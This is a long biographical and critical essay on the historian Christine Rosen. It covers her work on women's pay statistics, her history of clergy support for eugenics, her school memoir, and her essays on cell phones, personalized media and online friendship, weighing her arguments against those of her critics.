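# Christine Rosen: historian, editor and critic of technology

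## Her career, from Emory University to the American Enterprise Institute

Christine Rosen (born 1973) is an American historian who writes about technology and its effects on people's behavior. She is a senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a center-right think tank in Washington, D.C. She also writes a column for *Commentary*, a conservative monthly, and co-hosts its daily podcast. Her first books, written under her birth name, Christine Stolba, were about women's pay. *Preaching Eugenics* (2004) is a history of the clergy who backed the movement to improve heredity by controlling who has children, and *My Fundamentalist Education* (2005) is a memoir of a school that taught the Bible as literally true. Her latest book, *The Extinction of Experience* (2024), is about what people lose when screens replace direct contact with the world.

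She grew up in St. Petersburg, Florida, she told The Heartland Institute's book podcast, *Ill Literacy*. She earned a BA in history from the University of South Florida in 1993 and a PhD from Emory University in Atlanta in 1999. Her field at Emory was American intellectual history, according to Family Action Network's speaker biography, *Christine Rosen*.

She taught history at Emory in 1997 but made her career in Washington. The reference entry *Rosen, Christine 1973–* lists her at the Independent Women's Forum from 1999 to 2002, first as director of economic projects and, from 2000, as a senior fellow. The Forum is a conservative women's organization that favors free markets and opposes much of what feminist groups ask of government. The American Enterprise Institute made her an adjunct scholar, an outside affiliate, in 1999.

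### The books on women's pay

*Women's Figures* first appeared in 1996, though biographies usually date it to 1999. AEI and the Forum published the first edition together (Furchtgott-Roth and Stolba, 1996), three years after Stolba finished her BA. It had 71 pages, with 30 graphs and 5 tables, and argued that women have achieved equality in education, work and the law, according to the publisher's summary (AEI Press, 1996). Her co-author, Diana Furchtgott-Roth, became a fellow at AEI. The 1999 edition reached a wider public.

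The book's target was one statistic, the 74 cents that women earned for every dollar men earned. Campaigners used the ratio to set the date of Equal Pay Day, the spring date when women have supposedly made up the previous year's shortfall, and President Clinton treated it as evidence of wage discrimination. *Lies, Damned Lies and ...*, an admiring column apparently by George Will, describes the book's answer in some detail.

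They start by adjusting the gap for age, occupation, experience, education and time in the workforce. They argue that most of the remaining gap comes from decisions women make outside work, above all about children. Four in five women have children, and a quarter of working women work part time, often for that reason. Women who expect to have children also tend to choose occupations with flexible hours and skills that hold up better during years away, such as teaching rather than engineering. Men fill most of the jobs that pay extra for strength or danger, and they were 54 percent of workers but 92 percent of those who died at work. They consider sex discrimination, which had by then been illegal for three decades, a negligible cause of the gap.

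The main statistic behind this is that among people aged 27 to 33, women who had never had a child earned about 98 cents for each dollar men earned. If employers underpaid women for being women, the reasoning goes, childless women should earn less too, and they hardly did.

Furchtgott-Roth and Stolba had a similar reply on the "glass ceiling," the supposed barrier below the top jobs. A federal commission had pointed out in 1995 that women held only 5 percent of senior management posts at the largest companies. The two writers answered that such posts normally go to people with an MBA and 25 years' experience, and that women had earned just 4 percent of MBAs in 1970. By the late 1990s the share was almost 40 percent, so according to this "pipeline" theory, more women would reach the top jobs in time.

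The 98-cent figure is accurate enough for young people without children. The Institute for Family Studies' *The Gender Wage Gap Shrinks While the Parenthood Gap Grows* found no statistically significant difference in 2018 between the earnings of single, childless men and women in their later twenties. Independent Women, the Forum's successor organization, still makes this point. Its *Takeaways What Drives the Pay Gap* (2025) reports that the gap for single childless women is almost nothing, and that it widens from about age 25.

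But the figure comes from the years of working life when the gap is smallest. Pew Research Center's *The Enduring Grip of the Gender Pay Gap* reports that women generally start out closer to parity with men and lose ground as they get older. A study of a wider range of workers, summarized by the American Sociological Association, found a 10 percent gap among those who had never married and had no children, against 23 percent among married parents. Family accounted for much of the overall gap in that study, but 36 percent of the gap was unrelated to family. In the same 2018 data, women aged 25 to 29 were also more likely than men to have four years of college or more (37.5 percent against 30.7 percent). If single, childless people follow that pattern, equal earnings mean that the women were getting less for the same education.

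The most serious objection from economists is about the word "choice." Nobody in the dispute thinks the raw ratio compares men and women in the same job. Dollars & Sense's *"Equal Pay" Is Not So Equal* (2016), a reply to a later version of Furchtgott-Roth's argument, says that the ratio compares all men and women who work full time. The dispute is about what an adjustment proves. Holding occupation and experience constant treats them as things women freely chose. But if a firm steers women away from its better-paid jobs or passes them over for promotion, the harm appears in the data as a difference in occupation or experience, and the adjustment removes it. A small adjusted gap is therefore compatible with a lot of discrimination, though a large one wouldn't prove discrimination either, since surveys miss many things that affect pay. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank,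 argues from several measures that the gap can't be explained away.

Some of the explanations also don't fit the headline ratio well. It leaves out part-time workers, so women's part-time work can lower it only indirectly, by leaving women who later go full time with less experience. Differences in hours also explain little of the gap. By Independent Women's own count, full-time men work 8.3 hours a day and full-time women 8.0, a difference of under 4 percent, while the gap in annual pay among full-time workers has been around 20 percent.

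The pipeline argument has held up worse than the rest. When the first edition came out, women had been catching up for two decades, and more of them were graduating every year. The American Economic Association's *The stalled progress of gender equality in the US labor market* reports that wages converged quickly from the mid-1970s to the mid-1990s, then stopped converging, although women kept gaining in education. According to Pew, women earned 65 cents for every dollar men earned in 1982, 80 cents in 2002 and 82 cents in 2022. The stall doesn't refute the claim about children, since most women still have them, but it counts against the idea that time and education would close the gap.

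Furchtgott-Roth and Stolba were right that 74 cents was never a measure of unequal pay for equal work, and that parenthood matters a great deal. But neither point implies that discrimination is negligible.

In their second book, *The Feminist Dilemma* (2001), Furchtgott-Roth and Stolba argue that women now have equal opportunities but don't always choose what men choose. They contend that this is awkward for feminism, because a movement that has won its main demands has to find new reasons to exist. AEI Press's summary of the book is sharper, calling women's need for protective government programs a myth that feminists want to keep alive. The objection to the first book also applies here, because the pay figures don't settle whether opportunities are equal.

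In 2002 the Forum published Stolba's short study *Lying in a Room of One's Own*, whose title plays on Virginia Woolf's essay about women and writing. Stolba's earlier work had dealt with wage statistics, but *Lying in a Room of One's Own* argues that women's studies textbooks miseducate students. It was her last publication of this kind. Furchtgott-Roth (2012) updated the pay argument on her own in *Women's Figures*.

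### The New Atlantis

By then Rosen had long since changed subjects and moved to another think tank, the Ethics and Public Policy Center (EPPC), a conservative institute in Washington that applies moral and religious arguments to public policy. She became a fellow there, joined its project on biotechnology, and wrote about the history of genetics and the fertility industry.

The Ethics and Public Policy Center launched *The New Atlantis*, a journal of technology, ethics and politics, on May 20, 2003, when American politicians were arguing over stem cells and human cloning. "Policymakers know too little about science," Eric Cohen, the journal's editor, said in the center's *The New Atlantis Journal Launches* (2003), and he said scientists gave too little thought to the consequences of their research. In the first issue's lead piece, Leon Kass, President Bush's chief adviser on bioethics, wrote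 about drugs and genetic techniques that might change what Americans mean by happiness. Rosen wrote about DNA databases and the erosion of privacy.

The journal took its name from Francis Bacon's 1627 fable about a society that lives by advanced science. Its editors read the tale as both a promise and a warning. They wanted the journal to ask how science can flourish without "destroying or dehumanizing us," and to understand what technology does to human life and aspiration. The second aim covered phones and televisions as well as embryos, and it became Rosen's specialty.

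Rosen has come close to saying that she co-founded The New Atlantis. On The Heartland Institute's podcast, she recalled that "a small group of friends and I" started the journal more than twenty years earlier. Documents from 2003 give her a smaller role. Writers Write's *Think Tank Launches Technology and Politics Magazine* (2003), a launch notice, lists Cohen as "editor and founder," Adam Keiper as managing editor, Yuval Levin as a senior editor, and Rosen only as a contributor. The masthead of the next issue, summer 2003, which The New Atlantis (2008) later put online, lists her as a senior editor alongside Levin.

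The journal's later statements fit those documents. The New Atlantis' *A Note to Our Readers* (2017) names Keiper as a cofounder, as does American Purpose's *Adam Keiper*. Rosen's own biography at The New Atlantis lists her only as a senior editor. She can fairly be described as part of the circle around the journal at its start, who wrote for the first issue and had joined the editors by the second. Cohen and Keiper were the founders, and EPPC was the founding institution.

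According to The New Atlantis, Cohen edited the journal until February 2007 and Keiper edited it for the next decade. EPPC was the sole publisher until 2010, when it formed a joint venture with the Center for the Study of Technology and Society, a small think tank Keiper had founded. That center became the sole owner on January 1, 2018, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center's *The New Atlantis Becomes Independent* (2018).

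Rosen has stayed on the masthead of The New Atlantis throughout, in recent years as an adviser, but most of her writing for the journal dates from its first five years. Twelve of the sixteen pieces on her author page appeared between spring 2003 and spring 2008. The page lists nothing between a review in 2013 and an essay on home security cameras in winter 2024.

### Magazines, fellowships and the return to AEI

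She spent much of that interval editing. She ran *In Character*, a magazine about the everyday virtues, and co-edited *Acculturated* (2011) with Naomi Schaefer Riley, a collection in which 23 writers look for moral worth in reality television, video games and other popular entertainment. She then edited a web magazine of the same name that grew out of the book. She also held a Future Tense fellowship, for work on technology and society, at the New America Foundation, the only center-left think tank among the Washington institutes where she has held positions.

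In 2018 she was managing editor of *The Weekly Standard*, the neoconservative political magazine that William Kristol had founded. Kristol had praised *The New Atlantis* at its launch, and Keiper had left that journal in 2017 to run the *Standard*'s books and arts pages. The magazine closed in December 2018. Rosen has also been a distinguished visiting scholar at the Library of Congress. She is a fellow at the University of Virginia's Institute for Advanced Studies in Culture, which studies cultural change, and has chaired a discussion group there on knowledge, technology and culture.

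Rosen was already writing a monthly column for *Commentary*, "The Way We Live Now," in the mid-2010s, when she was still editing *Acculturated* and the All American Speakers Bureau was offering her for engagements. She later became a senior writer at the magazine and is now a columnist again. It is less clear when she began co-hosting the podcast, but she was doing so before *The Extinction of Experience* came out in September 2024. Tikvah's *Christine Rosen*, a biography from a Jewish educational foundation, listed her as a co-host while the book was still forthcoming. By November, the Hoover Institution (2024) was introducing her as a co-host of a daily show.

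That same Tikvah biography lists her as a senior fellow at AEI, so the fellowship also predates the book. GBH's *Christine Rosen*, from her years at *Acculturated*, still lists her as an AEI adjunct scholar. Her New Atlantis biography, written when she was a senior writer at *Commentary*, says she "was for many years" an AEI adjunct, and Philanthropy Daily introduced her in the same period with no AEI title. She seems to have let the adjunct affiliation lapse and then returned in a more senior post some time before September 2024.

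Her colleague Yuval Levin, the other senior editor on the 2003 masthead, directs social, cultural and constitutional studies there, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Our Scholars*. Rosen's subjects at AEI are American history, society and culture, technology, and feminism, which she first wrote about for the institute in 1996.

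## Her books on eugenics and on a fundamentalist schooling

While she was a fellow at EPPC, Rosen published *Preaching Eugenics* (2004), a history of the ministers, rabbis and priests who took part in the American eugenics movement. She drew on the records of the American Eugenics Society, the religious press and the private papers of several clergymen. She told the Center for Bioethics and Culture (2006) that she had set out to learn how religion and science were related in the early twentieth century and what part eugenics played in that relationship, not to write an exposé.

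Eugenics was then a respectable cause. Its supporters wanted people with supposedly good heredity to have more children ("positive" eugenics) and people with supposedly bad heredity to have few or none ("negative" eugenics). Indiana passed the first compulsory sterilization law in 1907, and the Supreme Court upheld Virginia's law in *Buck v. Bell* (1927). By 1940 doctors had sterilized more than 35,000 Americans, according to *Good breeding* (Hall, 2004).

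Rosen's argument begins with the fact that educated people saw eugenics as respectable modern science. Many ministers had loosened their hold on traditional doctrine and wanted their churches to help fight poverty, crime and disease. Eugenics gave them a remedy with the authority of science. Liberals and modernists, who wanted their faiths to adapt to modern knowledge, therefore became its keenest religious promoters. In passages reprinted by Exegesis and Theology (2017), Rosen describes preachers who "embraced modern ideas first and adjusted their theologies later." She claims that religious leaders took up eugenics "precisely when they moved away from traditional religious tenets." Those who held to doctrine and biblical infallibility opposed it, and for a time were ridiculed.

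### Certificates, sermons and the Catholic opposition

Rosen's history of eugenics starts in Indianapolis in the 1880s with Oscar McCulloch, a Congregationalist minister who compiled histories of 250 poor families. Gardiner recounts in *The Betrayal at the Root of the Culture Wars* that McCulloch blamed their crime and begging on bad heredity, and blamed public relief for helping them multiply. He wanted to end the relief and have the state keep such families from having children.

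The first national eugenics campaign among the clergy promoted health certificates for marriage. In 1912 Walter Sumner, dean of the Episcopal cathedral in Chicago, announced that he would marry only couples with a doctor's certificate that they were "normal physically and mentally." Other clergy issued similar rules. John Haynes Holmes, a Unitarian minister in New York, urged liberal colleagues in 1913 "to perform nothing but health marriages." Cardinal Gibbons complained of "inquisitorial methods," and evangelical Protestants thought ministers should be saving souls. Charles Davenport, the biologist who ran the movement's research office, doubted the rules would work because the "unfit" could have children without marrying and some doctors sold certificates to anyone who paid.

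How eugenic the certificates were is debatable. A check for infectious disease protects a spouse but doesn't affect heredity, and Rosen concedes that the certificates were closer to hygiene. However, Sumner also asked about mental normality, which eugenicists believed was inherited.

In 1923 the American Eugenics Society planned a committee to win over clergymen, and by 1927 the committee had 39 liberal Protestants, two Reform rabbis and two Catholic priests. According to the Claremont Review of Books, the society held its first sermon contest in 1926, with a top prize of $500. Entrants had to preach to a congregation on whether the church has "any responsibility for improving the human stock." Rosen found that the sermons' most common theme was that religion and science are compatible. One preacher reworked the parable of the Good Samaritan, suggesting that a Samaritan who understood prevention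 would have stopped the thieves from being born. Phillips Osgood, an Episcopalian who won a prize, was campaigning for compulsory sterilization of the "feeble-minded" in Minnesota.

These sermons prove that some ministers would preach eugenics, but they are a poor sample of what liberal clergy believed, because the society offered the money and chose the subject. It also had good reason to publicize support from clergy. Baker (2014), in *Christianity and Eugenics*, reports that only five of the 99 names on the society's 1923 letterhead belonged to clergy. But in a booklet of endorsements, 19 of the 143 people quoted were clergy, and only eight had training in genetics.

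The two priests on the committee, John Ryan and John Cooper of the Catholic University of America, were critics inside the society. Ryan, best known for his campaign for a living wage, warned in 1928 that the "welfare" that eugenicists promised might be that of "a few supermen." Cooper said the movement was "steeped in the doctrine of superior races." *Bad Seed* (Jenkins, 2004) describes how Catholic lobbying defeated many eugenic bills. In New Orleans in 1928, Catholics and evangelical Protestants worked together to defeat a sterilization proposal. Pierce Butler, the Supreme Court's one Catholic, was the only dissenter in *Buck v. Bell*, but he wrote no opinion, so his reasons can only be inferred.

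Pope Pius XI condemned eugenic sterilization on December 31, 1930, in the encyclical *Casti Connubii*, and the society's Catholic members resigned. He based his argument on the limits of government, writing that where no crime has taken place, magistrates have "no direct power over the bodies of their subjects." A person with no attachment to Catholic doctrine could accept this argument, and the Claremont reviewer notes that it is more secular than the reasoning of many religious supporters of eugenics.

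### Whether liberal theology explains the support

Historians have largely accepted the pattern Rosen describes, but they disagree about its cause. Larson, in *Eugenics*, also finds that the movement divided modernist believers from traditionalist ones. Jenkins accepts Rosen's account and draws from it a warning for churches that follow educated opinion.

Amy Schwartz's review in the Wilson Quarterly, *Preaching Eugenics*, is the most critical. Schwartz argues that Rosen never convincingly connects eugenics with the Social Gospel, the Protestant movement that sought to redeem society as well as individuals. She has a point, because Social Gospel ministers blamed social problems on bad conditions and campaigned for better housing, health and nutrition, while eugenicists blamed heredity. McCulloch moved from one view to the other, but the theology did not require him to. Rosen's own evidence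 also complicates her case. Matt Reynolds, in Christianity Today's *When Pseudoscience Swallowed Scripture*, credits her with recording that liberal pastors often doubted the hereditary explanation, kept defending charity and restrained their more radical allies.

Schwartz also objects that most of the clergy backed only the milder measures, and that Rosen is vague about the difference. Schwartz is right about the majority, though Osgood and others did defend sterilization. She adds that preachers who dropped eugenics when it went out of fashion had been "parroting conventional wisdom." This supports Rosen's argument more than it weakens it, because Rosen accuses them of following educated opinion.

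Baker disputes that believers passively surrendered orthodoxy to a secular cause. He argues that the churches also influenced the society, which toned down its public message to avoid offending them. Its *Eugenics Catechism* followed its definition of eugenics with 15 questions about what eugenics was not, including "breeding human beings like animals." He also points to the British geneticist R. A. Fisher, a devout Christian who saw eugenics as a natural addition to his faith. But by Baker's own account, the society mostly hid or postponed its controversial aims, so the churches seem to have changed its wording more than its program.

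The main rival explanation is class and race. Amy Laura Hall, a theologian, grants that progressive Protestants may simply have wanted to reduce suffering, but finds it equally plausible that they were protecting their own middle-class standing by contrasting their "fit" families with those of the poor. Jenkins, despite his agreement with Rosen, says that eugenics caught on because it gave social prejudices a scientific basis.

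The sociologist Melissa Wilde has tested this on a larger scale by studying 31 denominations' views on birth control. She told Penn Today that nine religious groups began calling for legal contraception in the late 1920s and early 1930s because they believed in eugenics and feared "race suicide." White Protestant women were having about two children each, and newer immigrants, mostly Catholic or Jewish, about four. Black denominations such as the African Methodist Episcopal Zion Church also believed in social reform, but they questioned eugenics and stayed silent on contraception. In S-USIH's *Book Review of Birth Control Battles* (2021), Allie Roberts finds Wilde convincing but asks whether theology deserved more attention, since the silent churches appealed to Christ's "gospel of love." Wilde studies support for birth control and treats belief in eugenics as a cause of it, so she doesn't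 fully explain where that belief came from.

Comparing the groups suggests that both explanations are partly right. The Black churches are evidence that reforming religion didn't lead to eugenics among people whom eugenicists despised. The Reform rabbis support Rosen's explanation, since Rabbi Max Reichler looked for eugenics in the Talmud even though a eugenicist's 1917 survey at Ellis Island classed 60 percent of arriving Jews as "morons." But Reform Jews were mostly richer and longer settled than the new arrivals, so class may have mattered there too. Progressive politics can't be the whole answer either, because Ryan was a leading economic reformer. Liberal theology probably removed an obstacle to eugenics, and class and race made eugenics attractive.

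There were exceptions on both sides. Wilde found white southern churchmen who opposed birth control reform but were "devoted to eugenics in relationship to blacks." Bunk's *The Eugenics Roots of Evangelical Family Values* covers a later period and traces some of the evangelical broadcaster James Dobson's ideas about marriage to eugenics. In 1932 the left-wing theologian Reinhold Niebuhr attacked liberal Protestants' faith in science. Wesley J. Smith mentions Niebuhr in *Death Duties*, a friendly review in the Washington Examiner. His main complaint is that Rosen gives the opponents of eugenics too little space.

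The conservatives who did oppose eugenics also had mixed reasons. Some were defending the weak, or marriage. But Jenkins notes that eugenics alienated evangelicals partly because it was tied to evolution, and to that extent they reached the right conclusion by rejecting sound science.

### Embryo screening

Rosen thinks eugenics has come back in private form. She made the case in an essay for *The New Atlantis* (Rosen, 2003), a year before the book. The essay begins with Dor Yeshorim, an organization that screens ultra-Orthodox Jews before marriage. Rabbi Josef Ekstein founded it in 1983 after losing four children to Tay-Sachs, an incurable disease that usually kills by age three or four. A child can inherit it only if both parents carry the gene, and then the risk is one in four. Dor Yeshorim takes blood from high-school students and gives each a number. When a matchmaker proposes a couple,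 the organization checks both numbers and advises against the match if both are carriers. By 2003 it had tested more than 135,000 people, and no Ashkenazi participant had had a child with Tay-Sachs.

She finds this hard to criticize for a disease that is always fatal, in a community that cares for sick children and opposes abortion. Her doubts begin with the conditions Dor Yeshorim added later, such as cystic fibrosis and Gaucher's disease, which are not always fatal. Ekstein denied that this was eugenics, because the group doesn't manipulate genes. Rosen answered that the early eugenicists didn't either. They too talked of "prevention" and tried to regulate marriage, using health certificates.

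The comparison is a good objection to Ekstein's argument but a weaker description of Dor Yeshorim. Carriers can still marry anyone who doesn't carry the same disease, and can have as many children as they like, whereas the eugenicists wanted to decide who was fit to be a parent.

Her worry about embryo screening is broader. In preimplantation genetic diagnosis, a clinic takes one or a few cells from an embryo created by in vitro fertilization and tests their DNA before deciding whether to implant it. Doctors had used it in about 2,000 births by 2003. Rosen argued that its use would spread from fatal childhood diseases to mere risks of later illness, and that it would let parents choose the child they want as well as reject one they don't. She also thought that once screening became normal, declining it would start to look irresponsible. "It's now a duty, not a choice," the law professor Karen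 Rothenberg told her about testing that had become standard care for some patients.

One of her examples doesn't support this well. In 1998 a New York couple sued a fertility clinic after their child was born with cystic fibrosis. The clinic knew that the egg donor was a carrier and hadn't told them. The court allowed them the cost of the child's care, and Rosen found the ruling "chilling." But the clinic's duty was to inform the parents, and the ruling didn't require the parents to screen.

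The obvious objection is that a parent's choice is very different from a state's order. Newsday reports that Dor Yeshorim's community sees the absence of state coercion as the critical difference. The ethicist Ronald Green argued more fully in *Babies by Design* that genetic selection wouldn't be eugenics, because the state wouldn't enforce it, the science would be sound and the motives wouldn't be elitist. Rosen replied in *Parenting in the Age of Mechanical Reproduction*, published in The New York Sun. Green had proposed keeping parents' choices in line with those of "most other informed members of society," and she pointed out that informed people had once sterilized people they considered unfit. She also expected social censure to partly take the place of law, as people blamed parents of disabled children for births they could have prevented.

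That is a reasonable warning about pressure, but blame is very different from a compulsory operation. In a 2004 interview that Mars Hill Audio (2025) reissued, she went further and said that today's practices could become more harrowing than the old ones, including Germany's, because only consumers' whims restrain them. This seems wrong about the past, because forced sterilization injured living people who could not refuse, and a market that leaves parents free to decline doesn't do that.

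The better part of her case doesn't depend on coercion. Hall asks whether the old eugenics was wrong only because the state imposed it, or because it ranked people by their worth, which private selection can also do. The philosopher Robert Sparrow, in *A not so new eugenics*, argues that the gap between old and new eugenics is "not that large at all" in the work of two leading advocates of enhancement, because their moral theory is hard to reconcile with the freedom they promise parents. Others distinguish screening from eugenics. ScienceBlog's *Is Eugenics Ever Okay?* cites the Center for Genetics and Society, which supports genetic screening but wants policy to guard against its risks.

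Rosen was right that screening would expand. In a September 2026 article listed on the Center for Genetics and Society's *The New Eugenics*, Gaia Ghirardi, Arno Van Hootegem and K. Paige Harden write that Americans can already pay to screen embryos for behavioral traits.

### *My Fundamentalist Education*

Believers who clung to biblical infallibility come out best in *Preaching Eugenics*, and Rosen had spent nine years at a school run by such people. *My Fundamentalist Education* (2005) is her memoir of Keswick Christian School in St. Petersburg, which she entered in 1978, aged five. The school had ties to the Moody Bible Institute, a fundamentalist college in Chicago that preached "separation from the world."

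Children at Keswick memorized verses of the King James Bible from kindergarten. In "sword drills" they held up their Bibles, waited for the principal to call out a chapter and verse, and raced to find it. Fourth graders had no science textbook, according to Salon's *Reformed school girl*, because they learned geology from Genesis. "Who do you think is right, Darwin or God?" the teacher asked. Fifth graders studied the Book of Revelation, and Rosen began to see signs of the Last Days in the Ethiopian famine and Soviet missiles. The school also condemned alcohol, dancing, rock music and most television. Rosen was learning about evolution in summer classes at the local science center, and she tried to reconcile it with what Keswick taught by supposing that Noah's flood had happened much earlier than her teachers said.

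Reviewers describe her family's religion differently. Salon calls her parents "perfunctorily Methodist," and Kirkus Reviews (2005) says only that they weren't the most devout couple. The memoir describes a household with almost no religion. Charlotte Allen, in the Washington Examiner's *God in the Details*, reports that by the time Rosen was kindergarten age, nobody at home had been inside a church for years. Her Methodist baptism had been her mother's idea. On Sunday mornings the adults drank Bloody Marys by her grandparents' pool. Her father and stepmother chose Keswick because the nearest public school was in a rough neighborhood. Her mother, who lived apart from them, later became a fervent Pentecostal and took her daughters to services with faith healing and speaking in tongues, practices Keswick disapproved of.

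Her parents took her out of Keswick after eighth grade. They had realized how far the school's teaching was from their own views when it told students to stop buying snacks at a nearby 7-Eleven because the chain sold *Playboy*. They sent her to another Christian school. She gradually lost her faith later, and now describes her life as "entirely secular."

Reviewers most wanted to know how that happened. In her New York Times review, reprinted as Magill's *Faith based* (2006), Leah Hager Cohen called the book powerful on its own terms but said that Rosen never really questions the differences between home and school. Cohen also wanted more history and politics, and complained that Rosen doesn't explain why she stopped being a fundamentalist. That last complaint is slightly too strong, since Rosen writes in the epilogue that she couldn't do what she wanted in the world while keeping "a faith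 whose first principle is separation from it." But she doesn't describe how the change happened, and Allen and the Salon reviewer, who both enjoyed the book, also thought the ending was its weak point.

Rosen still has her King James Bible, which she calls "something of extraordinary beauty and power," and she considers the schooling worthwhile because it made her read it. She also credits her teachers with a "respectful yet questioning tone" that gave her the beginnings of skepticism. The Salon reviewer doubts this because the teachers in the earlier chapters mostly hector. Rosen's habit of close reading may well have come from Keswick, but the questions she describes came largely from the science center and the public library.

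## How she came to criticize technology

Rosen was still writing about reproduction when she worked out the argument she later used against phones and music players. In *Why Not Artificial Wombs?*, published in the third issue of The New Atlantis (2003), she discussed experiments that might let a child develop entirely outside a woman's body. A team in Tokyo had kept a goat fetus alive for three weeks in a container of warm fluid. At Cornell, Hung-Ching Liu had grown a lining like that of the womb, in which an embryo implanted and grew for six days. Meanwhile, doctors were saving babies born earlier and earlier. Rosen thought the two lines of research might eventually meet, though one fertility specialist she quoted said a working artificial womb was decades away.

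Rosen granted that an artificial womb could help women who had lost their wombs to cancer or had repeated miscarriages. But she worried that once it was available, its controlled nutrition and lack of exposure to alcohol could make it look safer than pregnancy. Parents would then ask why they should risk pregnancy, and insurers might refuse to cover it. She had also predicted that embryo screening would turn from a choice into a duty. She argued, too, that pregnancy itself attaches a mother to her child. That argument is weaker, because she accepts adoption as real motherhood, and adoptive mothers become attached to children they never carried.

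In early 2004 Rosen turned to ordinary devices in "Romance in the Information Age," an essay on Internet dating for The New Atlantis. She thought e-mail, cell phones and search engines were changing how people feel as well as how they communicate. In her view, people were looking each other up instead of slowly learning to trust each other, and they were revealing too much too soon. Dating sites also made them advertise themselves as a list of traits, she thought.

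Her evidence came mostly from interviews. One woman had secretly installed spyware on her boyfriend's computer and learned that he was arranging to meet strangers for sex. This is a poor example of technology eroding trust, since the woman was already suspicious and turned out to be right. A man described fleeing from a woman who swamped him with calls, e-mails and faxes, but he also said that e-mail had helped a later courtship. "Technology itself is not to blame," Rosen concluded. She blamed people's ignorance of its dangers and their lack of self-restraint, a view she soon moved away from.

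Over the next few years she also wrote about video games, digital images and expensive kitchens. Mars Hill Audio described her subject as "consumer technologies," the kind that change how people conduct relationships and spend their time, rather than industrial systems.

### Cell phones and public space

By the time Rosen published *Our Cell Phones, Ourselves* in the summer of 2004, more than 158 million Americans had wireless service, up from about 340,000 in 1985. She accepted the usual reasons for carrying a phone, convenience and safety. Americans made nearly 156,000 emergency calls a day on wireless phones in 2001. But she complained that phones strengthened people's ties with those they already knew at the expense of the strangers around them.

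She took her explanation from Erving Goffman, a sociologist who studied how strangers behave around each other. Goffman held that people in a public place have to stay "in play," alert and responsive to the others. They may read or doodle, because they can stop at any moment. Someone absorbed in a phone call is physically present but mentally elsewhere, and everyone else has to listen. Rosen also borrowed Kenneth Gergen's term for this state, "absent presence." She saw it in shoppers who didn't greet the cashier and in women at her local playground who pushed a swing while talking to somebody else.

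She had good evidence that phones annoyed people. Rude phone use was the top complaint among diners in the Zagat restaurant guide, and *USA Today* reported that 59 percent of people would rather visit the dentist than sit next to someone on a cell phone. She also asserted that strangers were losing trust in one another, but she didn't measure this, and irritation isn't the same thing. Michael Bull, a British researcher she quoted in her next major essay, questioned how often people talk to strangers in public anyway.

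Rosen no longer expected self-restraint to work. She argued that etiquette campaigns would fail because people always find reasons why their own call matters. She suggested confining phones to designated areas, as is done with cigarettes. Amtrak had begun to do the reverse by setting aside "quiet cars" for passengers who wanted to avoid phone calls. The comparison with cigarettes is loose, since smoke injures bystanders and a phone call only irritates them. When she made a similar case in *The New York Times Magazine* in 2005, a commentary from the Mises Institute, a libertarian organization, counted it among attempts to "disparage liberating technology."

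She was more perceptive about texting. An etiquette coach had recommended it as the polite alternative to a call, but Rosen objected that people who text withdraw from the people around them just as much as those who call. Phones are mostly silent now, but their users still withdraw in this way.

### Egocasting

Rosen's next major essay, *The Age of Egocasting* (2005), starts from the television remote control. She defines egocasting as "the thoroughly personalized and extremely narrow pursuit of one's personal taste." The word plays on "broadcasting," which sends everyone the same program, and on "narrowcasting," the term for cable channels devoted to a single interest.

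In Rosen's account, the remote control let viewers leave a program as soon as it bored them. Digital video recorders such as TiVo then let them choose when to watch, skip the commercials and receive suggestions based on what they had liked. The iPod gave listeners the same control over music. With each device, people came across fewer things they hadn't chosen. Audiences already tend to pick material that confirms their beliefs, so Rosen expected more control to mean fewer surprises. People who are never surprised have little reason to develop their taste, and they lose patience with anything that takes time and effort to enjoy, such as a first opera.

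She thought these devices changed the programs too. An MTV executive said that shows now had shorter scenes and faster cutting because viewers kept changing channels, and other programs began without opening credits to stop people from leaving. The economist Lynne Kiesling (2005), who heard Rosen on NPR, found it naive to claim that technology transforms what people consume. The claim is well supported for television, since people in the business gave this explanation themselves. That doesn't show that television got worse. Rosen dismissed *The Sopranos* and *The Wire* as "manufactured drama," and critics now rank both among the best series ever made. Both are also slow and demanding, the kind of television she thought viewers would stop tolerating.

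There was little evidence that people's tastes had narrowed. Only about 4 percent of American homes had a digital video recorder, and about 1 percent of Americans owned an iPod. A British trade group reported that households with TiVo watched three more hours of television a week than others, and another study put the increase at five to six hours. These findings are good evidence against TiVo's claim that it gave people their time back, but they don't show that people watched a narrower range of programs.

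Rosen's musical example is evidence against her claim about narrowness. She describes an iPod owner who goes from Bach to Cuban dance music to a Buddhist's memoirs in one sitting. That person has broad taste and a short attention span. Rosen writes, "Sampling is the opposite of savoring," which is a fair complaint about shallow listening but doesn't support her claim.

For politics she relied on the law professor Cass Sunstein, who argued in *Republic.com* that people who filter their own news lose the unplanned encounters democracy needs. She found his diagnosis "compelling" but doubted his remedy of having websites link to opposing views.

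Researchers have since tested the political version of this idea under the name "filter bubble." Naijia Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term Exposure to Filter-Bubble Recommendation Systems Has Limited Polarization Effects*, built a video site that resembled YouTube and tested it with nearly 9,000 people. Some saw balanced recommendations and others saw slanted ones, which had little effect on their views about policy. The experiments were too short to rule out a slow effect over years, and they didn't measure taste in music or art. Still, there is little evidence so far that personalized media hardens people's opinions, as critics feared.

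Rosen drew on older critics. Walter Benjamin had argued in 1936 that film turns its audience into inattentive critics, and she applied this to people who post reviews on Amazon or vote on *American Idol*. She took from Joseph Wood Krutch the fear that people would become devoted to machines that had learned their preferences, and from Lewis Mumford the point that machines, unlike people, make no demands.

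The essay draws much more on Benjamin than on Neil Postman, though one might expect Postman to be central to it. His *Amusing Ourselves to Death* (1985) argued that television turns public debate into entertainment, and Rosen's only mention of him in the essay is a line she quotes from the book about television as children's first teacher. Two decades later, in her Hoover Institution interview, she mentioned him only in passing. Postman influenced her more than these brief mentions suggest, because he also held that a medium shapes people whatever its content.

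### Virtual friendship

*Virtual Friendship and the New Narcissism* (2007) came out when MySpace had over 100 million registered users and Facebook had recently opened to the general public. Rosen starts by defining friendship as a relationship in which people trust each other and, over time, tell each other things they keep from everyone else. She concludes that friendship needs privacy, and calls public friendship "an oxymoron."

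She argues that a public list of friends gives people a new reason to make them. MySpace displayed how many friends each user had and let users rank them publicly. A long list was a sign of status, so users had a reason to add people they hardly knew. One Facebook user with 800 friends admitted to a "competitive spirit" about raising the number. Users also have to constantly maintain this status, which makes them anxious and keeps them coming back to the site.

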